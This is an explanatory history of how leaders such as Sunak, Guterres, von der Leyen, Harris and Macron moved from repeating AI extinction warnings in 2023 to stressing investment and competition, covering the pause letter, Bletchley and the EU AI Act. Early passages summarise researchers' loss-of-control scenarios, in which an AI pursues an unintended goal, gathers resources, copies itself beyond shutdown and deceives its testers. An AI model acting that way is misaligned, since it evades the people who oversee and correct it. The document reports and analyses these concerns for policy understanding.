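# How heads of government moved from warning of AI extinction risk to promoting AI opportunity, 2023 to 2025

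## The researchers' warnings of 2023 and how to read a leader's statement

In 2023 UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated researchers' warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten human survival. By February 2025, when governments met in Paris for an international AI summit, leaders spoke mainly of investment, growth and competition. In the autumn of 2026, warnings that people might lose control of AI returned.

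In 2023, leaders were responding to two short public documents from that spring. The signers of the first wanted companies to pause training more powerful AI. The second contains nothing about speed, so a leader could repeat its warning, the gravest in the field, without taking a position on whether AI development should slow down.

### Why some researchers think AI could end human life

The argument is about future systems that are more capable and more independent than the chatbots of 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) gives a short version of it, and the journal *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had shared a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks.

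Bengio and colleagues' argument starts with companies trying to build general AI systems that match or beat people at most mental work and can act on their own towards a goal. Developers train such a system with a reward signal, a score for good outputs, rather than programming its goals directly. The score only approximates what developers want, and the training data never covers every situation, so the system can come out of training with a goal that nobody chose. If it is capable enough, it might gather money and influence to pursue that goal, and copy itself to servers around the world so that nobody could stop it. Past some level of skill, people could no longer direct, correct or shut down the system, which is known as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues thought the harm could then escalate as far as "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

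Researchers have seen small, harmless versions of the early steps in this chain in the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

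People could also lose control of AI without any system rebelling. A company or an army that pays people to check every AI decision may fall behind a rival that does not, and so control gradually passes to AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control whether people passively cede control or AI systems actively undermine it.

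The last link, from loss of control to mass death, is the least worked out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the same series, notes that researchers had described the pathways to catastrophe only in broad strokes. It adds that loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. Extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all or nearly all people, is therefore separate from the risk of losing control, and a speaker can accept either one without the other.

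Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and a minority with very high estimates raised the mean to 16.2%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two recent estimates. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% with no time limit. These are personal guesses about different periods, and even together they do not measure the risk.

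On the other side, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. That may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't show which side is right.

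### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, which Fortune (2023) described as among the most vocal groups calling for more AI regulation.

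The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of the largest computing facilities, legal liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research.

The proposed pause was narrower than a ban on AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared nine days after the letter's date, its staff explained that products already on the market could stay there and that most research could continue. They suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, since most researchers treat computation as a fair proxy for a model's power. They believed that the laboratories would like a pause but felt pressure from competitors, which a commitment by all of them would relieve. They also conceded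 that the governance work on their list would take longer than six months, but did not say what should happen if the rules were not ready when the pause ended.

OpenAI had already accepted part of the idea. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to create new models. The letter quoted this passage and replied, "That point is now," so the disagreement with OpenAI was at least partly about timing.

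More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Pranksters also added some false names in the first days. No pause followed, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged a year later.

The second document, the *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence of 22 words, released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, this time including the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had also signed, but Yann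 LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and led AI research at Meta, had not.

The sentence was short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message" and that the Center wanted to unite people who disagreed about remedies. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, was less charitable, arguing that the lack of detail attracted company leaders because it emphasised the power of their technology without limiting their future options. Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Meyer pointed out that the new text avoided this problem by not calling for a pause. Meyer also repeated critics' objection to the letter that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as propaganda and bias.

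Hendrycks and Meyer disagreed about motive, but on either account, signing the statement did not show how fast the signer thought AI should be developed. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell advised on the letter and also signed the statement, so the two documents did not come from opposed camps.

### Three questions

A leader who echoes these warnings may be adopting the researchers' whole case or only the first part of it. A reader can tell which by asking three questions.

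| Question | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the speaker acknowledge extinction risk or loss of control? | Yes, loss of control; the word "extinction" does not appear | Yes, extinction |
| Does the speaker ask for safeguards? | Yes: audits, regulators, liability and more | None named |
| Does the speaker ask for slowing? | Yes: a pause of at least six months or, failing that, a government moratorium | No |

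A speech about fake videos or lost jobs does not count as a yes to the first question, however grave its tone. A leader who says "Some experts believe AI could end humanity" is reporting other people's fears, which acknowledges the risk without necessarily believing in it.

A safeguard is a requirement, such as testing, outside evaluation or incident reporting, that does not itself aim to slow development. Altman and the Center for AI Safety both supported measures of this kind, and neither position amounts to a call for a slowdown. Altman supported government licences for the makers of the largest models in the same month as the statement. The Center wrote separately that it backed several policy proposals, including legal liability for AI developers.

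Slowing means deliberately reducing the pace at which frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, becomes more capable. It can be a pause, as in the letter, or a cap, such as the limit on computing growth that OpenAI had suggested. It can also be a limit that companies or governments agree among themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreed limit of this kind, with superintelligence meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Slowing still had support inside the companies in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist argued that no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

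Whether a demand counts as a call to slow AI development or a call for a safeguard depends on its aim. A rule that every new model must pass an inspection will delay some models, but a minister who wants the inspection for its own sake is asking for a safeguard. Conditional demands are harder to classify. In their consensus paper, Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems if worrying abilities appeared, until adequate protections were in place. That is more than a testing requirement and less than a call to slow down now. It is fairest to record such a demand as support for slowing development, with the condition stated.

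A statement by Secretary-General Guterres can be used to test the method. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, 2025) recounts that he urged world leaders to adopt a governance model for the "existential threat" from "runaway development of AI without guardrails". He acknowledges the risk and calls for safeguards, so the first two answers are yes. "Runaway" hints at worry about speed, but the remedy he names is guardrails, so on these words the third answer is no.

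*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, uses a similar separation, coding whether a speaker saw threat or opportunity apart from what the speaker wanted done. Members of governing parties were somewhat more likely to describe AI as an opportunity, and opposition members were somewhat more likely to favour regulation or restriction. The finding is a correlation and concerns jobs rather than extinction. Still, it suggests that people in office may lean towards opportunity language whatever they think of the risks, so a prime minister who talks about growth has not necessarily stopped believing in the danger.

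### Who counts as a head of government

A head of government leads a country's executive. This is the prime minister in the United Kingdom and the chancellor in Germany. The president of the United States is both head of state and head of government. The United Nations' *Heads of State, Heads of Government, Ministers for Foreign Affairs* (2021) has separate columns for the two posts, with the entry "Same as Head of State" for countries that combine them.

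France is a less clear case, and it matters because President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris summit. The French head of government is formally the prime minister, whom the president appoints, but the president holds real executive power and speaks for France at summits. An executive president therefore belongs with prime ministers and chancellors on the question of who steers a country's AI policy.

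Guterres, von der Leyen and US vice presidents are not heads of government. The UN Secretary-General runs an international organisation. The president of the European Commission leads the body that proposes European Union law, which gives that office more influence over AI rules than most prime ministers have, but the Commission is not a national government. A US vice president is the president's deputy. Their statements still matter because they presented the warnings, or the case against them, to audiences that included many heads of government. Vice President Kamala Harris joined President Joe Biden in May 2023 to discuss regulation with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and a later vice president, JD Vance, delivered the American speech in Paris. These statements are evidence of what governments were hearing and, in the vice presidents' case, of what an administration wanted known, but they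 cannot show that a head of government endorsed slowing AI development.

A former officeholder's signature does not count either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, among the notable signatories. She had left office by then, and in Estonia the prime minister, not the president, leads the government.

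## May to November 2023: leaders repeat the extinction warning

In the five months after the extinction statement, Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak all repeated its warning in speeches, and US Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar claim. They differed in how much of the warning they accepted. Most attributed the gravest claims to experts, then proposed their own remedies. Even at this stage, all four also promised benefits from AI.

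### The first official statements

On 24 May 2023, before the extinction statement was public, Sunak discussed AI's risks with Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who signed it less than a week later. In a joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the four reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", but gave no view on how likely the existential threats were. They were firmer about the benefits, writing that Sunak "made clear" that AI could "positively transform humanity".

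The remedies were mild. The company heads discussed voluntary measures, and the government defended what it called an agile approach to regulation, meant to unlock opportunities while reducing risks. The companies also agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in start-up funding. The taskforce would help the government build AI capability and improve public services, and would also develop methods for AI safety.

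António Guterres went further on 12 June, while presenting a policy brief mainly about hatred and disinformation online. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he told reporters that the loudest warnings about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, came from its own developers. He said these "scientists and experts" saw AI as an "existential threat" and ranked the danger "on a par with" nuclear war. He wanted the world to take their warnings seriously.

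Guterres's paraphrase was stronger than the original statement. The signatories had asked the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they had not said that the dangers were equally large. Within two weeks of the statement, the press had strengthened the claim again. *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) presented the comparison as Guterres's own warning in its headline and first sentence, and only further down quoted him crediting it to scientists.

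Guterres quickly turned from the extinction warning to present harms. He told the reporters that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing". He said four times that hatred and lies online were causing harm "now", to democracy, public health and much else. Critics of the pause letter had made much the same complaint, but Guterres also passed on the extinction warning.

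Guterres returned to AI on 18 July, when the UN Security Council, at Britain's request, held its first debate on the subject. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he warned in his own voice that terrorists, criminals or governments could use AI to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and he called its interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology "deeply alarming". He again attributed the warning of existential risks ahead to others, this time to AI's "creators themselves".

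He came closer to adopting the warning in two further remarks. He told the Council that without action on these risks, "we are derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". He also argued that the UN's founding charter gives it a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that AI "poses just such a risk". He had accepted the duty to act that would follow if the experts were right, but he still stopped short of their claim, because a long-term global risk need not be a risk of extinction.

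Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, and offered three possible models for it: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The atomic agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants, while the climate panel reviews research and has no power over anyone. Guterres did not choose between the models, but he wanted the new body to run "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He also wanted countries to agree by 2026 on a binding ban on lethal weapons that operate without human control, a measure that would not limit the pace of AI research.

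Guterres told the Council that technological innovation would never again "move as slow as it is moving today". He treated this acceleration as something to prepare for rather than slow down, and he closed by calling for "a race to develop AI for good". When he launched an advisory body on AI that autumn, he recalled watching a video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak (*António Guterres (UN Secretary-General) on launching the Secretary-General's Advisory Body*).

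### Von der Leyen's narrowing window

Ursula von der Leyen read out the extinction statement word for word in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". Just before quoting it, she said that people should not underestimate "the very real threats" from AI. That comes close to endorsing the warning, although she did not say which threats she meant.

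She then said action was urgent because AI was "moving faster than even its developers anticipated", which left "a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly". Von der Leyen wanted lawmakers to adopt the AI Act, the European Union's planned law on AI, as soon as possible, and companies to commit to its principles voluntarily before it came into force. Someone who had signed the pause letter could have argued from the same premise that developers should slow down.

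The rest of her plan mixed caution with promotion. She proposed minimum global standards for safe and ethical use, and a global scientific panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the climate panel that Guterres had mentioned. A few paragraphs after the sentence about human extinction, she announced that Europe would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train their models. The warning and the offer were compatible because she presented the danger as careless development rather than development itself, under the headings of guardrails, governance and "guiding innovation".

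Von der Leyen's speech also covered the economy. Shortly before turning to AI, she promised to propose cutting companies' reporting obligations by 25% and announced that Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, would write a report on European competitiveness. She called the AI Act a "pro-innovation" law.

### Sunak at the Royal Society

Sunak gave the subject more time than any of the others when he spoke on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) began by saying he would have preferred to give the "easy speech", "the one in my heart", about AI's opportunities, but that the "right speech" had to address people's fears first.

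He drew on a risk analysis that his government had just published, which included an assessment by the intelligence services. He warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build, help terrorists spread destruction, and help criminals with fraud and cyberattacks. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through superintelligence. He stated these dangers in his own voice, but raised extinction only by quoting the experts' statement in full immediately afterwards.

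Sunak softened the message almost at once. He said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted to act, because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" however unlikely they were, and because so many of the biggest developers were giving the warning. A person can accept both reasons without thinking extinction likely, but they don't settle how much a government should do. A small chance of human extinction could justify a testing laboratory, but it could also justify the moratorium in the pause letter. Sunak decided how much to do based on his view of regulation.

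Sunak said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", partly because he believed in encouraging innovation as a matter of principle, and partly because nobody could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". The pause letter had started from much the same ignorance but called for developers to stop while experts wrote the rules. Sunak's argument applies only until governments understand the models, and he named no date or test for deciding when that had happened.

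Sunak said that only the companies were testing the safety of their models, that they did not always understand what the models might become capable of, and that they had incentives to build the best ones "quickest". The Future of Life Institute's staff had cited the same competitive pressure as a reason for all laboratories to pause together, but Sunak used it to argue that the state should test the models too, so that companies were not "marking their own homework".

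For this reason, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that day, calling it the world's first. Its staff would test new types of AI for problems ranging from bias to "the most extreme risks of all". As he described it in the speech, the companies gave Britain access to their models out of trust, without any law requiring it. His long-term goal was for countries to work together to make sure that AI systems were safe before their release.

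He added that AI was developing quickly, so shared understanding of the risks had to keep up. He proposed a global expert panel inspired by the climate panel, as von der Leyen had done the month before. This choice of model suggests limited ambition, because such a panel assesses evidence but does not restrict anyone.

In May, Sunak presented the £100 million taskforce as a way to build AI capability and improve public services, as well as to work on safety. He later described it as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world", and in the same speech promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers, and a further £100 million to speed up the use of AI against incurable diseases. He did not say how many years each sum covered, so they are only roughly comparable, but by his own figures safety was a small part of Britain's spending on advanced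 computing.

Sunak argued that "the future of AI is safe AI" and that a country that led in safety would attract jobs and investment. Roughly the last third of the speech is about such gains. He praised Britain's tax and visa rules for entrepreneurs, described software that did a week's paperwork for benefits tribunals in under an hour, and raised hopes of nuclear fusion, cheaper food and cancer vaccines. Near the end he said he made "no apology for being pro-technology". This part of the speech depends very little on the earlier warning and could have stood alone as a speech about AI opportunity.

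### Biden's order and Harris's wider definition

Joe Biden did not mention extinction when he signed his executive order on AI four days later. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden and Harris (2023) spoke about deepfakes, fraud, privacy and discrimination. Biden also mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and social media that keeps teenagers on their phones.

Loss of control, which is closer to what the researchers feared, was missing from the president's speech but appears in the order issued the same day. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, includes it in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts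 make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and enabling "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Until the government had written its guidance on testing, companies also had to report any tests of whether their models could copy themselves.

Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of these models to report their training plans, security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would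 take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Biden overstated what the order's reporting clause would do. He told the audience that the order would "make companies prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used". Such a rule would let the government keep an unproven model off the market, but the clause was a lighter safeguard that only obliged companies to send in information. The order was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

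The order was also meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its principles include attracting the world's AI talent and helping small developers compete. In late October 2023, governments were also competing to lead in AI safety. Biden called the order the most significant action any government had ever taken on AI safety, security and trust. Four days earlier, Sunak had told his audience that Britain was doing "far more than other countries" to keep them safe.

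Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on 1 November, the opening day of Sunak's summit. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she named AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons and noted that people often call these the existential threats of AI. She agreed with the label because, "of course, they could endanger the very existence of humanity". Harris made this claim herself, whereas Sunak and von der Leyen had quoted experts for a claim that strong. But her examples involved people misusing AI, and she did not mention AI escaping human control.

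She then argued for a broader meaning of "existential". When an older man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy whose citizens cannot tell fact from fiction. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. This broader definition was deliberate. A White House official listed it first among the goals of the speech in a background note, which the American Presidency Project reproduces in *VP Supplemental Pool visit to London #2* (2023).

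There is a good case for Harris's broad definition of "AI safety". The term's meaning affects what the new institutes test and whom they protect, and harms like those in her examples were already happening. But the definition groups extinction, which is irreversible, with harms like wrongful imprisonment, where a court can free and compensate the victim. The term therefore no longer picks out what worried the signatories of the extinction statement. Harris distinguished the two kinds of threat in her own text, but under her definition a government could stop talking about extinction and still be talking about AI safety.

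She was more willing than Sunak to regulate. She said companies' voluntary promises were only a first step because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before the public. She announced a US AI Safety Institute and called for legislation that would not stifle innovation. She also rejected "the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. If those two aims never conflict, protecting the public never requires slowing or pausing AI development.

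| Speaker and date | Claimed in the speaker's own voice | Credited to experts or developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak, 24 May | AI could transform humanity for the better but needs guardrails | Nothing; existential threats were a topic of discussion |
| Guterres, 12 June | The warnings deserve to be taken seriously | AI is an existential threat on a par with nuclear war |
| Guterres, 18 July | Misuse could kill on a huge scale; AI is a long-term global risk | Existential risks lie ahead |
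| Von der Leyen, 13 September | The threats are "very real" | AI carries a risk of extinction |
| Sunak, 26 October | Losing control of AI is possible but very unlikely | AI carries a risk of extinction |
| Harris, 1 November | Cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence | The label "existential threats" |

Sunak is the only head of government in the table. None of the four asked for AI development to slow down.

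### Leaders with other priorities

Two days after Guterres compared AI with nuclear war, Emmanuel Macron promised at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, that France would "invest like crazy" in AI (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). The article's headline, *France President Emmanuel Macron isn't worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, goes beyond its evidence, since the article quotes nothing from Macron about the destruction of humanity. It is safer to say that he was urging French start-ups to catch up with American and Chinese rivals while other politicians were repeating the extinction warning.

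Macron was answering Arthur Mensch, whose company Mistral AI was four weeks old and had just raised €105 million. Mensch had asked how Europe would produce its own champions, and added that the rules under discussion in the European Parliament could well hamper innovation. According to the French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023), Macron's 16-minute reply covered new regulation as well as support for start-ups, but near the beginning he conceded that the United States and China were "moving much faster than we French and Europeans". He too was worried about speed, but because Europe was moving too slowly. His plan included €500 million for five to ten centres of AI research and training, according to the French Government's *France 2030 : Emmanuel Macron annonce un effort sans précédent* (2023).

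Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, talked about fairness and jobs. At the B20, the business forum of the G20 group of large economies, he listed retraining, algorithmic bias and AI's effect on society as the main concerns. Swarajya quoted these remarks in *India seeks global framework for ethical use of artificial intelligence*. The Federal's *PM Modi calls for ethical use of AI* (2023) dates the speech to 27 August and reports that he called for a global framework. In December he promised the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum whose summit India was hosting, that the technology would leave no country behind, according to the text in the Prime Minister's Office of India's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023). He argued that people would trust AI if its makers dealt with ethical, economic and social concerns and if the Global South had a real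 part in developing it.

Japan, under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, held the G7 presidency in 2023 and used it to run the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. G7 members also agreed on joint projects on disinformation and election integrity. None of these safeguards depended on any view about extinction.

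Xi Jinping, China's president, is its most powerful politician, although the premier is formally head of government. His long speech on 18 October to the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting on China's overseas infrastructure programme, included two sentences on AI. In *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development*, Xi (2023) announced a Global AI Governance Initiative and offered to promote "sound, orderly and secure AI development". China's ambassador to the UN then sent Guterres the initiative's full text (Zhang 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

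In the letter Zhang forwarded, the Chinese government wrote of "unpredictable risks" and wanted developers to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". This concern about losing control takes up half a sentence in a list that also covers data quality and traceability. More of the letter is about access to AI. The government wrote that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI, and it opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that would hold others back. The letter does not name the United States, but American limits on selling advanced chips to China were the obvious target. Biden defended those limits at his signing ceremony a week later. Because China regarded limits on its AI industry as coercion, it was unlikely to welcome a cap on AI development, especially one that left its rivals ahead.

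### The Bletchley summit

Sunak's AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. Sunak had invited China despite some objections, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, including the United States, China, India, Japan, France, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) only lists the countries represented, though news reports, such as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*, usually refer to signatures. Many of the representatives were ministers, so a country's name on the list is stronger evidence of what its government would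 accept than of what its prime minister or president believed.

The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the declaration. In its strongest sentence, the governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for loss of control. Governments that disagreed about extinction could all accept the word "catastrophic", because it covers both a man-made epidemic that kills a million people and an event that kills everyone. The first sentence of the UK Government's text is about AI's "enormous global opportunities".

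The governments made modest promises. They resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks and, "as appropriate", to act on them. They would build policies based on risk, while recognising that their approaches might differ, and support an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI. They encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration sets no limits on models and contains no deadlines or penalties. It cites AI's "rapid and uncertain rate of change" as a reason why understanding the risks is urgent. ITPro reported both approval and calls for more specific commitments.

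The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), all the countries present welcomed a "State of the Science" report under Yoshua Bengio, which later took that name. Sunak had asked for something similar a week earlier. The report gave Bengio, one of the best-known supporters of a pause, an official role, though his task was to summarise evidence rather than recommend policy.

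A smaller group agreed on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, but not China or India. Ten companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. They agreed that models should be tested before and after release, and the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders did some of the testing. Each government would invest in this "depending on their circumstances". The plans were not legally binding on the companies.

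The participants disagreed about which risks were most urgent. Some thought present threats to democracy, human rights and equality were as urgent as the dangers of future models, much as Harris had argued in London that day. According to the UK Government's summary, they also discussed tougher measures than those in the declaration. One was to put the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Another was to presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, and to require it to pass checks before release. Governments might also test models early in training, when it could still be stopped. Any of these measures could have delayed a new model, even if that was not their purpose. The participants put them off until the next summits, in South Korea and France.

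## December 2023 to January 2025: growth moves to the front

France, Germany and Italy all agreed at Bletchley, on 1 November 2023, that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. By the end of that month, their governments were working together to keep binding rules for such models out of the European Union's AI Act. They cited competition as the reason, and over the next fourteen months other governments also cited competition to justify very different decisions. Leaders still mentioned safety in their speeches during this period but no longer put it first, and by January 2025 some treated worry about AI as an obstacle to growth.

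### The quarrel over the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, with stricter rules for riskier uses. After ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament also wanted rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. Macron objected in a video message to a Paris start-up event on 17 November 2023. Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive", and that the law should cover uses "rather than the technologies themselves".

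A day later, Italy, France and Germany set out their position in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three countries welcomed the Act as a whole but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety test results. There would be no penalties at first. Sanctions might come later if developers repeatedly broke the code without correcting the problem, but only after an impact assessment.

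The three governments also rejected a two-tier system with extra duties for some models. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), Parliament had suggested that a code of conduct should at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments wanted the code to bind everyone because they feared that customers would otherwise trust smaller European companies less. This seems inconsistent with their request for lighter burdens, since Parliament would have exempted the small companies, but duties as light as a model card would have burdened them little.

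The paper's central claim is that risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". This is reasonable for many harms, since the same model can be harmless when it writes birthday poems and unfair when it ranks job applicants. But the claim does not fit loss of control. A model that deceives its testers or copies itself to other computers is dangerous whatever its customers bought it for, and perhaps before it has any customers. The same three governments had traced the danger to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" in the UK Government's Bletchley text. A government could hold both positions if it thought such models were still far off, or that codes of conduct would be enough to contain them. The joint paper contains no argument for either view, only a wish to secure models "against abuse".

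Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* called the new position a U-turn. Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, accused the three governments of bowing to the technology industry, and ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reports that she rejected "innovation versus regulation" as a false dichotomy. Kamala Harris had made nearly the same argument in London four weeks earlier. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, did see a conflict between the two, and told Reuters that Europe could join "the top AI league" only if it regulated the uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

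The three governments failed to make the rules for foundation models voluntary. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the Act on 8 December after almost 40 hours of talks, according to DataEthics' *How the EU became world champion in democratic regulation of artificial intelligence*. DataEthics says Mistral AI, the French start-up whose founder had questioned Macron at VivaTech that June, led the president to oppose parts of the draft. Investors already valued the company, less than a year old, at about €2 billion.

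Macron criticised the deal three days later at an innovation event in Toulouse. He called the rules "not a good idea", as translated in Brussels Signal's *EU’s AI regulation framework ‘not a good idea’, Macron says* (2023). According to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*, he said Europe could choose to regulate "much faster and much more strongly than our main competitors", but it would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He also said that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans", and that the law would need another look if it caused Europe to lose its leading companies.

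Macron's point was that Europe's rules cannot keep an industry safe if the industry is in California, and that a continent without leading developers has little influence over how they behave. Someone who feared extinction could also make this serious argument, but Macron did not connect it to that fear in the remarks that Brussels Signal reports. He also pointed out that Britain would be free of the restrictions. Sunak had explained in October, in a speech largely about AI's dangers, why Britain would not rush to regulate. Within seven weeks, Macron was using British restraint as a reason for Europe to regulate its own companies more lightly.

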